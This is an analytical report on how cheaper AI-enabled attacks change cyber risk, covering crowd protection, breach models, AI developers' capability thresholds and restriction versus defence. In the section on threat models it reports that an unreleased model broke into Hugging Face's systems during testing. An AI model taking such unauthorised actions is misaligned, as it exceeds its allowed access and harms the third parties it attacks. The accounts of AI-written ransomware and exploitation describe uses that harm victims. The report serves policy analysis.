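Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1 per cent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that 1 per cent have a dog whose name a program could find online, and that 1 per cent have a bank username it could find. An attack that tries dogs' names would then open one account in every million. If 100 criminals try it, they all reach the same account and have to share the money. If the account holds $100, each criminal gets an average of $1 per million people attacked, so the attack loses money even though the password is terrible.

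People with weak passwords are therefore safe because other people have better ones, which economists call free-riding. This works because the attacker can't tell the two groups apart without spending resources on attacking both.

Florêncio and Herley's model covers consumers and excludes companies, state hackers and anyone with a motive other than money. Being one of many possible targets protects companies less than consumers, because there are fewer companies, each is worth more, and an attacker can find some of their weaknesses with little effort by scanning from outside. But any criminal who attacks companies for money still needs to make a profit.

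Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, developed the argument by splitting the criminal's work into choosing a target, getting in, and turning access into money. Choosing a target is hard. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal then has to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. Without one, most of the worthwhile targets go unattacked too. Herley concluded that most assets escape harm because nobody targets them, and called the attacker's costs "the principal brake on attacker effort".

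Herley notes that if attacks cost nothing, computer security's old assumption that every target faces an attacker who tries everything would apply again. Attacks are never free, but the cheaper they get, the less anyone can rely on being too unimportant to attack.

### What cheaper attacks change

A simple ratio shows how much shelter the crowd provides. If attackers cannot tell who is vulnerable, an attack breaks even when:

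share of targets that succumb = cost per target ÷ gain per success

Suppose a criminal earns $2,000 from each small firm successfully attacked, and a skilled person's time makes each attempt cost $500. The attack is profitable only if more than 25 per cent of attempts succeed, so up to a quarter of firms can lack the control that stops it without making the attack worthwhile. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $5, the attack becomes profitable once more than one firm in 400 lacks the control. These numbers are invented, but any hundredfold fall in cost also cuts the share of firms that can safely lack the control a hundredfold. No control in DSIT's survey is nearly widespread enough to protect the firms without it when an attempt costs $5.

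Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted a change of this kind. They observed that attackers had always had to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. A language model can read each victim's files and adapt, so an attacker can tailor attacks to many victims. Mistakes matter less than in legitimate work, because an attacker whose model fails in 10 per cent of cases loses only about 10 per cent of the income.

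Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were wrong. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5 per cent of its results were wrong. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, against $1.50 for the conventional tool. In May 2025 the researchers therefore judged that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but they expected falling prices to change that. The extortionist who used Claude Code that year was already tailoring ransom demands in much the same way.

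*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model plans and writes a ransomware attack as it goes. A complete run cost about $0.70 in model fees, and a small open-weight model could bring that close to zero. Average ransom payments had passed $2 million by then because gangs concentrated on large victims, and the researchers expect automation to make smaller victims worth attacking too. The $0.70 excludes many of a criminal business's expenses, such as money laundering. But it suggests that the cost of an attack's labour, which used to protect small firms, may soon fall to almost nothing.

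The difficulty of turning access into money could slow this down. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive stolen funds and pass them on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and AI doesn't obviously make mules easier to recruit. Ransomware gangs mostly avoid this problem by having victims pay them directly in cryptocurrency. As more criminals adopt the tools, competition will also reduce the profit from each victim, but that does little to help the victims, who may have several intruders instead of one.

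The British survey shows no surge in attacks up to the end of 2025. The share of businesses reporting any breach or attack was 43 per cent, the same as a year earlier, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3 to 1 per cent. This is weaker evidence for the aggregate claim than it would be if harm depended only on how many organisations had the basics, because attacks were still fairly expensive then and the survey ended about nine months before the NCSC saw AI-aided attacks begin to rise.

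### A worked example

An invented example can separate the effects of more attacks, wider coverage and better attackers. In it, 600 of 1,000 organisations apply the baseline controls, and each attempt to break into one of them has a 1 per cent chance of success. The other 400 lack some of the controls, and each attempt against one of them has a 10 per cent chance.

If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and an organisation faces *k* independent attempts in a year, its chance of at least one breach is:

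1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An organisation's chance of avoiding a breach is (1 − p) for one attempt and (1 − p)ᵏ for all k attempts, so its chance of being breached at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying this last figure by the number of organisations in each group gives the expected number breached.

| Scenario | Breached, with controls | Breached, without controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coverage, one attempt each | 6 | 40 | 46 |
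| 60% coverage, five attempts each | 29 | 164 | 193 |
| 90% coverage, five attempts each | 44 | 41 | 85 |
| 90% coverage, five attempts each, and controls weaken to 5% | 204 | 41 | 245 |

From the first row to the second, attackers make more attempts but gain no new ability, and the number of victims quadruples. It doesn't quite rise fivefold because the table counts each organisation once, even if it is breached more than once. About 85 per cent of the victims still lack some of the basics, much as before, so the observed claim remains just as true.

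If attackers try each organisation five times, raising coverage from 60 to 90 per cent prevents 108 breaches. Each organisation that adopts the controls lowers the expected total by 0.36, four times the reduction of 0.09 when attackers tried only once. The remaining 85 breaches are still nearly double the original 46. Even full coverage would leave 49, so better coverage alone could not quite undo the effect of the extra attacks.

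In the last row, AI also makes attackers better at defeating the controls, and their chance of breaching a covered organisation rises from 1 to 5 per cent per attempt. The total nearly triples to 245, more than before coverage improved, and five in six victims now have the basics in place. At 60 per cent coverage, the same attackers would have breached about 300 organisations, so the improvement still prevents about 55 breaches, roughly half as many as it did before attackers got better at defeating the controls.

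The row also understates the harm to organisations without controls, because it keeps the chance that each attempt against them succeeds at 10 per cent. Attackers who become five times better against good defences would probably improve against bad ones too. If the chance rose to 20 per cent, the 100 organisations without controls would have 67 victims instead of 41.

### What the example leaves out

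The formula treats each attempt as independent, which is often wrong. If five attackers try the same stolen password, either all of them get in or none do. If every attempt on an organisation simply repeated the first, five attempts on each would still produce only 46 breaches. The real total should fall between 46 and 193. AI probably moves it towards the higher figure, because an agent that fails with one method can immediately try another.

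Attackers also don't spread their efforts evenly. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) studied attempts to exploit software flaws and concluded that attackers quickly work out whether a firm has countermeasures and see no point in continuing if it does. The person who attacked FortiGate firewalls in early 2026 behaved the same way. Suppose the attackers in the second row give up on each covered organisation after one attempt and redirect the other 2,400 attempts to the 400 organisations without controls, which then face 11 attempts each. Breaches among covered organisations fall from 29 to 6, but the total rises from 193 to about 280.

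Organisations also share suppliers and software, which doesn't necessarily change the average number of breaches but makes a very bad year more likely. Independent attacks would produce close to 193 victims every year. If all 1,000 organisations used the same program, there might be very few victims in most years and several hundred in a year when attackers exploited a flaw in it.

Counting each victim once hides repeat attacks. DSIT found that businesses that suffered cybercrime had a median of three incidents in a year but a mean of 19, so a small group of victims accounts for much of the total. Most of the incidents were phishing.

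The largest simplification is treating all losses as equal. Suppose a breach costs £10,000 at 999 of the organisations and £100 million at the other, which processes payments for hospitals. In the second row, breaches at the 999 would cost about £1.9 million in total. The payment processor has every baseline control in place, but its 4.9 per cent chance of a breach would add an expected £4.9 million. Moving 300 small firms from poor to good security would reduce expected harm by about £1.1 million, while halving the processor's risk would reduce it by more than twice as much.

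## What do the capability thresholds of AI developers assume about defenders?

In the worked example, attackers quadrupled the number of victims just by making more attempts, without getting better at defeating the controls. An AI developer could easily overlook such a change. Most large developers publish a frontier safety policy, which requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI and Meta have defined their cyber thresholds largely by what a model can do to well-defended targets, so a model that only multiplied attacks on badly defended organisations might stay below them.

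### The targets in the policies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in July 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) had covered more companies, including Meta, in January. The table combines their findings and quotes each company's wording for the target.

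| Policy | Level | What the model must be able to do | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "reasonably hardened targets" for whole operations; "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" for flaws |
| OpenAI, same policy | Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a general goal | "many hardened real-world critical systems"; "hardened targets" |
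| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 (September 2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not described |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Cyber 1 | Compromise a company-sized network from start to finish, automatically | "best-practice-protected", for example "Fully patched, MFA-protected" |
| Meta, same policy | Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them | "current popular, security-best-practices software" |
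| Meta, same policy | Cyber 3 | Run long frauds and scams that cause widespread economic damage | "individuals or corporations" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 (February 2026) | None | No cyber threshold | None |

One measure in OpenAI's 2023 draft policy did not depend on a target. Jackson and colleagues report that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, but Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

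OpenAI has also described High differently since it published the 2025 version. According to TechInformed, the company defined it as either developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company and industrial networks. "Well-defended" sounds stricter than "reasonably hardened", but giving meaningful help requires much less capability than automation.

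OpenAI announced in August that it would change the framework again, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite had begun. OpenAI still used the existing definitions when it rated its next model in September.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped cyberattacks as a category in version 3.0 of its policy. Version 2.2 had listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks but left the exact threshold undecided. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, and Jackson and colleagues note that a separate compliance document sorts AI-enabled attacks into risk tiers. As of July 2026, however, no result from its hacking tests committed the company to any safeguard under its main policy.

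Meta's Cyber 1 threshold comes closer than any other developer's to stating that AI-enabled attacks do limited harm if defenders follow basic security practice. It names two baseline controls, and a model would cross it if an automated attack could take over the network of an organisation that has both. Meta's Cyber 3 covers fraud, which patches and firewalls do not prevent. G42, a smaller AI developer in Abu Dhabi, counts attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", so its threshold does not depend on how well the target is defended.

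### How OpenAI came to rate a model Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as if every new model could reach High. It first treated a released model as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High and that the company could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6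 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the first OpenAI model at that level. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again includes evaluations for Critical.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. The browser flaws let it run commands on the underlying computer, and the operating system flaws let it turn an ordinary user's account into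 an administrator's.

In these tests, "hardened" describes a product whose makers have built in many protections against exploits, whereas in AISI's Zero Energy test it describes a company's network. Even an organisation with every baseline control in place would still have been running that browser without a patch for the new flaws, because none existed. The result is therefore evidence against relying on patching alone, but it does not show how far an attacker would get afterwards in a network with restricted accounts and someone watching the alerts. OpenAI also had to judge that success against one browser and one operating system counts as success against "many" critical systems.

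### Zero Energy as a check on the thresholds

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test called Zero Energy, in which the models had to find their own route through a hardened network. That is almost exactly what OpenAI's Critical level covers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which independently supports a rating that OpenAI had made three months earlier on different evidence.

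The network lacked recent patches and had no security team, which weakens the support. The threshold doesn't define "hardened target", so it is impossible to say whether these gaps disqualify the network.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but the model failed every test on Zero Energy, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The rating could still be right, because a model can reach High by finding and exploiting useful flaws without completing a whole intrusion, and a "reasonably hardened" network may be easier to break into than Zero Energy. But a security manager can't tell from a High rating whether a model could get into the company's own network.

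Meta's Cyber 1 threshold requires a fully patched network, and Zero Energy lacked the fixes issued since the end of August. The attack would otherwise fit the threshold fairly well. Meta asks whether the model can carry out the attack quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took under 16 hours and cost $168. Meta's scenario ends in ransom or the theft of a company's most valuable secrets. AISI's test ended at administrator control, which would give an attacker a good start on either.

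The result is of little help in applying Google's threshold. Google compares the harm attackers could do using the model with the harm they could do without generative AI, and a fictional company has no losses to compare. Google would need to know how many real networks have a usable route, how many attackers would look for one, and what they would do once inside. It would also have to decide what counts as "severe scale".

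### Two ways for a threshold to go wrong

A threshold based only on attacks against hardened targets can miss the harm from mass attacks on weak ones. The person who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in early 2026 gave up on patched systems, and most users of the Artex attack framework chose cheap models over the leading ones. A developer that had tested those attackers' tools against a well-run network would probably have found little cause for concern.

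AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of the word "automating" in OpenAI's definition of High. AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it can automate their work, and the threshold could miss that. OpenAI's later mention of meaningful help partly addresses this. The definition could also cover mass attacks, because it begins with bottlenecks to scaling and one of its two examples doesn't mention hardened targets. An "operationally relevant" flaw could be in a small clinic's neglected website. What the threshold covers depends largely on how broadly OpenAI interprets this wording.

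A threshold set on any uplift, by contrast, would cover nearly every capable model, because nearly all of them help an attacker to write emails, scan for open ports or fix a broken script. It would therefore not help a developer decide which models need special treatment. OpenAI's 2023 draft could have classed a model as high-risk for doubling the speed of work that closed ports and MFA would have blocked anyway. The extra safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people doing defensive security work.

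How serious each error is depends on how many organisations have baseline controls. If every organisation had them, a developer could safely ignore the attacks they stop, but most British businesses lack some of these controls.

There is still a good argument for concentrating on hardened targets. A free model is often enough to guess a weak password, so holding back a leading model does little for the password's owner. But it may protect a company that free models can't break into. On this view, a threshold should measure what the new model adds to what attackers already have.

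Jackson and colleagues see a danger in comparing each new model with the previous ones. If each model makes attackers 10 per cent more successful than the last, and the developer accepts every increase as small, then after ten models attackers are about 2.6 times as successful as they were at the start (1.1¹⁰). Google avoids this by comparing its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI specifies no baseline in its cyber thresholds, though for biological weapons it compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

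Jackson and colleagues also object to words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably", which people can interpret differently, and to treating a threshold as a strict yes or no, since a risk manager would normally want a probability. They found that policies often leave unclear whether the model's user is a novice or an expert, which can entirely change a test's result.

### From a test score to an expected loss

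Estimating the harm directly is one way to avoid choosing between these errors. Anterola and colleagues attempt this, building on a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. The table lists the steps as Anterola and colleagues apply them to cyberattacks and shows where defenders' controls affect the estimate.

| Step | In the cyber model | Effect of defenders' controls |
|---|---|---|
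| Define scenarios | Five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to states, and ten kinds of attack | The choice of target fixes which controls the attacker meets |
| Build a risk model | Multiply attempts, chance of success and harm per success | Barriers lower the chance of success; quick response and backups can lower the harm |
| Estimate harm without AI | About $500 billion a year worldwide | The figure already reflects the controls organisations have |
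| Choose indicators | Mainly full completions of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range | The range is weakly defended and has no active defenders |
| Estimate what AI adds | More attempts, and a higher chance of success for the lower three tiers | The model assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI |
| Add up the total | Sum over all kinds of attack, then adjust for who can use the model | Controls that block several kinds of attack count separately in each |

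The central calculation is simple:

added harm = sum over kinds of attack of (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

Suppose attackers make a million attempts a year at one kind of attack, and 1 per cent succeed, each doing $50,000 of harm. The total harm is $500 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by 20 per cent and the chance of success to 1.2 per cent, the harm rises by $220 million, to $720 million. Controls that keep the chance of success at 1 per cent would cut the added harm to $100 million, all of it from the extra attempts. If better coverage instead halved the chance of success both with and without AI, the added harm would halve to $110 million.

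The starting figure of $500 billion comes from Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined two surveys of victims with data on security spending. Their 90 per cent confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure includes what organisations spend on defence, so a country that bought better security could appear to suffer more harm, at least until its losses fell.

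Murray and colleagues accept a test as an indicator only if current models have not already reached the top score, others have independently confirmed the test, and it has a clear link to real risk. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, fails because models already solve about 93 per cent of it. The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps, met the requirements in July 2026, when the best models averaged 22 steps. It may soon fail too, since newer models can now complete a harder range every time. At this rate, a threshold tied to one test will need a new test every few months.

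### How much the answer depends on defenders

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. About 73 per cent of that harm would come from low-skilled, high-volume attacks such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. Thresholds on hardened targets measure close to the opposite kind of attack. The split is weak evidence, though, because the researchers chose it themselves so that the parts would add up to $500 billion.

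Defenders use AI too, and Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against these common attacks. They therefore recalculated the total for different levels of help from it.

| Share of the added harm from common attacks that defensive AI prevents | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
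| All | About $18.25 billion |

Even the bottom row is far above $1 billion, which Anterola and colleagues use as the reference point for unacceptable harm. If the starting figure were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, that row would still be about $3.65 billion. On the central estimate, defenders would have to prevent all the added harm from common attacks and nearly 95 per cent of the rest to bring the total down to $1 billion.

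The $1 billion reference point is itself questionable. It comes from SB 53, a Californian law on catastrophic risk, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's worth of mostly small losses, and they acknowledge that exceeding $1 billion in this way does not mean meeting the law's threshold.

The calculation is weakest where it uses a test score to estimate success against real companies. Mythos Preview finished the test range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, so the researchers put its chance of success there at 60 per cent. But AISI deliberately built an attack route into that range. If only one real company in ten had a comparable route, the chance of success against a randomly chosen company would be 6 per cent.

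Another calculation in the same paper gives a figure much closer to that. It multiplies the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, using an earlier study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and puts the chance of completing the whole attack at about 8 per cent. Varying the chances for two phases, moving between machines and copying data out, gives a range of 5 to 12 per cent. If internal controls such as segmentation and restricted accounts cut the chance of moving between machines from 80 to 50 per cent, the chance of completing the attack falls by three-eighths.

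Anterola and colleagues present the 8 per cent as an illustration and leave it out of the headline total, because ransomware is a different kind of attack from the one in the range. Still, a 60 per cent chance and an 8 per cent chance would lead to very different policies. They draw a firm conclusion only about unrestricted public access, which exceeds the reference point at every starting figure they consider.

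Coverage is missing as a separate quantity, but it would be easy to add. If *c* is the share of targets with the baseline controls in force, the average chance of success per attempt is:

P = c × (chance against covered targets) + (1 − c) × (chance against the others)

With the earlier worked example's chances of 1 per cent for covered targets and 10 per cent for uncovered ones, raising coverage from 60 to 90 per cent lowers P from 4.6 to 1.9 per cent. Splitting P this way would also show whether a new model has improved against covered targets or only against uncovered ones. Improvement only against uncovered targets makes coverage more valuable, while improvement against covered targets makes the controls less effective.

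### A ladder of thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold with several levels, which they do not base on the dollar figures. The lowest is any full completion of The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Higher levels cover finding new flaws independently and, above that, breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. Using several levels is a sensible way to handle the choice of target, since a developer could require modest safeguards for success against a weak network and much stronger ones for success against a hardened one. Zero Energy, which AISI published later, would suit the highest level.

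The lowest level has a statistical flaw. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one completion is always enough, so the rule doesn't guard against a lucky run. For one completion in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. A single completion does prove that the model can succeed, but a developer worried about scoring errors could require two.

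Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to argue for a shared threshold. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. The contrast is real but a little unfair, since Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release anyway. The missing threshold instead affected whether outsiders could have known in advance that Anthropic would do so.

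### Adding up uncertain evidence with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a more flexible way to do these calculations. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows link it to whatever it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the others.

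A small hypothetical network shows how defenders affect the outcome of an attack. One node represents whether a model can run a whole intrusion by itself, and another represents whether the target has the baseline controls in force. Both point to a third node, which represents whether an attempted break-in succeeds.

| | Target has the controls | Target lacks some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Model can run a whole intrusion | 5% | 30% |
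| Model cannot | 1% | 10% |

Suppose 60 per cent of targets have the controls, and analysts see a 50 per cent chance that the model can run a whole intrusion. An attempt then has a 9.8 per cent chance of success. If the model completes a cyber range and the analysts raise their estimate to 90 per cent, an attempt's chance of success rises to 14 per cent. If the share of targets with the controls then rises to 90 per cent, the chance of success falls to 6.9 per cent, which is below the original 9.8 per cent.

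The same network also gives the probability that the victim of a break-in had the controls. With 60 per cent coverage and the higher estimate of the model's ability, that probability is about 20 per cent. If investigators found that half of all victims had the controls, the numbers in the table would have to change. Incident reports could therefore test the conditional claim, provided that investigators recorded which controls were working.

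Where data is scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use expert opinion, weighted by the expert's confidence. An expert's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of success might count as 20 imaginary attacks, two of which succeeded. If investigators then record five successes in 80 real attacks, the combined estimate is seven in 100. The more confident the expert, the more real attacks it takes to change the estimate, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few months.

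The table of probabilities in such a Bayesian network almost entirely determines how sensitive it is to defenders' controls. Insurance claims can suggest how much the controls help when the attacker has little or no AI, which is the bottom row of the example. Weakly defended ranges give some idea of the upper right-hand figure, for a capable model against a target without the controls. The upper left-hand figure, for a capable model against a target with the controls in force, has to come from very few tests, and Zero Energy is only one network. A Bayesian network would make this gap in the evidence obvious but wouldn't fill it.

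A network of the kind Jackson and colleagues describe would handle linked attacks better than the harm model does. Anterola and colleagues treat each kind of attack separately in the harm model, although stolen passwords often lead to ransomware and an attack on a supplier can lead to its customers being extorted. MFA that stops the password theft would also prevent some of the ransomware. Anterola and colleagues recommend that future models do more to link the different kinds of attack. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to be fairly small and to address narrow questions, and their own example covers phishing.

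### What capability tests leave out

Before most of these models existed, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that assessing a model's danger requires considering whether attackers would adopt it and how much damage they could do with it, as well as measuring its abilities. They asked for more realistic accounts of attackers' behaviour and for economic measures alongside test scores.

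Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism fit the tests of the time. OpenAI's models improved from 27 to 76 per cent on a set of hacking puzzles between August and November 2025, but a company could not tell from either score whether its own risk had changed. Cyber ranges address part of the objection because they require a complete intrusion. AISI's report on Zero Energy also gives figures in hours and dollars, the kind of economic measure Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted.

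Users of Artex may have preferred cheap models because the models were good enough or because they had weaker safeguards, and tests on cyber ranges can't show which. Ranges also don't measure damage. A test that ends with control of a fictional company doesn't show the harm that could follow, such as pharmacies no longer receiving payments.

But Jackson and colleagues warn that tests often underestimate what a determined attacker can achieve by combining a model with existing tools. When Booz Allen added supporting software to the model it had ranked 15th, that model performed as well as the best. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

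Jackson and colleagues themselves underestimated one threat. In January 2026 they described the compromise of a fully patched, well-protected environment as unlikely and dependent on abilities still in their infancy, and they criticised developers for focusing on it. Eleven months later, AISI's tests had come close to such a compromise. Their other concern, that thresholds would neglect ordinary attack techniques, has held up better, because those were the techniques attackers were using that autumn.

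### What a threat model should specify

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and against what defences. Most disagreements about these thresholds come from details that the policies don't specify. Five of these details make a large difference, and the table gives them for two invented cases.

| Detail | Extortion of small firms | Theft from a well-defended manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A low-skilled criminal who wants money from anyone | A skilled group that wants one company's designs |
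| Access to the model | An open-weight model with its safeguards removed | A leading model, through accounts opened under false names |
| Target's controls | Late patching, MFA on some accounts | Current patches, MFA on every account, few exposed systems, a segmented network |
| Number of attempts | One on each of 100,000 firms | 50 on the same company |
| Response | Nobody reads alerts until the next working day | A team responds at any hour |

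OpenAI now plans for two routes to severe harm: malicious users directing the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. The second became a practical concern after an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model in that position has its developer's computing power and no account to suspend, so a threat model written for criminals would misdescribe its access.

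Access to a model affects the expected harm even when the attacker and the model's abilities stay the same. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a number that is 1 for public access, lower when the developer vets users and monitors their use, and possibly higher for open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify. On their central estimate, vetting and monitoring would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion. They had no measurements showing that any company achieves this.

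A description of the target's controls should be specific enough for another evaluator to build the same network. For example, it could give a date and a maximum patching delay for "fully patched", and state whether "MFA-protected" covers every account. The evaluator could then change one control at a time and measure how much the model's success rate changes, which would provide more evidence about the conditional claim than another pass or fail on a single network.

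A model with a low success rate can still be a serious threat if attackers use it many times. Suppose it succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts against the small firms and 0.5 per cent of attempts against the manufacturer. The criminal then breaks into about 2,000 of the 100,000 firms, and the skilled group has about a 22 per cent chance of getting into the manufacturer (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) if its 50 attempts are independent. An evaluator might still call the model weak because both success rates are low.

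That last figure may be lower in practice, because a team that notices the early failures may shut the group out before it has made 50 attempts. If the team does so after ten, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The small firms' own alerts don't help them in this way, because each firm faces only one attempt and the criminal has finished before anyone reads the alerts.

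## Is it better to restrict AI models or to strengthen defences?

A developer can restrict a dangerous model within days, but that doesn't fix unpatched servers or weak passwords. Stronger defences help against attackers using any model, including one that nobody can withdraw, but they take years to spread. Restriction probably delays attackers by a few months, which is long enough for software makers to fix some widely used products but far too short for a million small firms to adopt basic security practices.

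### The case for putting defence first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

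Kapoor and Narayanan apply the idea to cyberattacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They compare restricting access to AI models with nuclear nonproliferation, which works partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months". To prevent misuse for longer than that, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary paid access, which would also cut off legitimate users. They call this approach brittle because it relies on a single barrier. A patched server, by contrast, resists an exploit whether the attacker wrote it by hand or used a leaked model.

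They also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Software makers ran them on their own code, and fuzzers became core defensive tools. The comparison is less reassuring for the models of 2026, because turning a flaw found by a fuzzer into an attack takes a skilled person, and a model can now do much of that work too.

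Kapoor and Narayanan write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk during the transition, and that an attacker can do harm without the slow organisational change that most uses of AI require. They also accept that a short restriction could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly object to governments using emergency powers to restrict companies because of harm that other people might do. That objection doesn't apply when a developer chooses to delay its own model, which leaves only the point about brittleness.

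Putting defence first has a practical weakness because it depends on many organisations acting. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. Britain has had similar trouble. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* describes an apparently exasperated NCSC calling for more political attention after years of delay to new cybersecurity laws. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI noted that the NCSC's 2025 review showed a 50 per cent rise in "highly significant" incidents, and thought the threat was growing faster than defences were improving.

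### How developers restricted their models in 2026

One argument for restricting AI models is that attackers can move faster than defenders. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need months to replace an exposed system. Restriction also needs only a few companies to act. They can lift it later, whereas nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

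Anthropic gave a further reason when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company as saying it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine these safeguards on a less risky model. Willison found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

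In June, Anthropic released its next model of this class in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had introduced three levels of access a month earlier in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Version | Who could use it | How it handled security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | A less capable model answered queries on some topics |
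| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Allowed code review, malware analysis and patch testing; still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Also allowed authorised test attacks, with stronger checks on the user |

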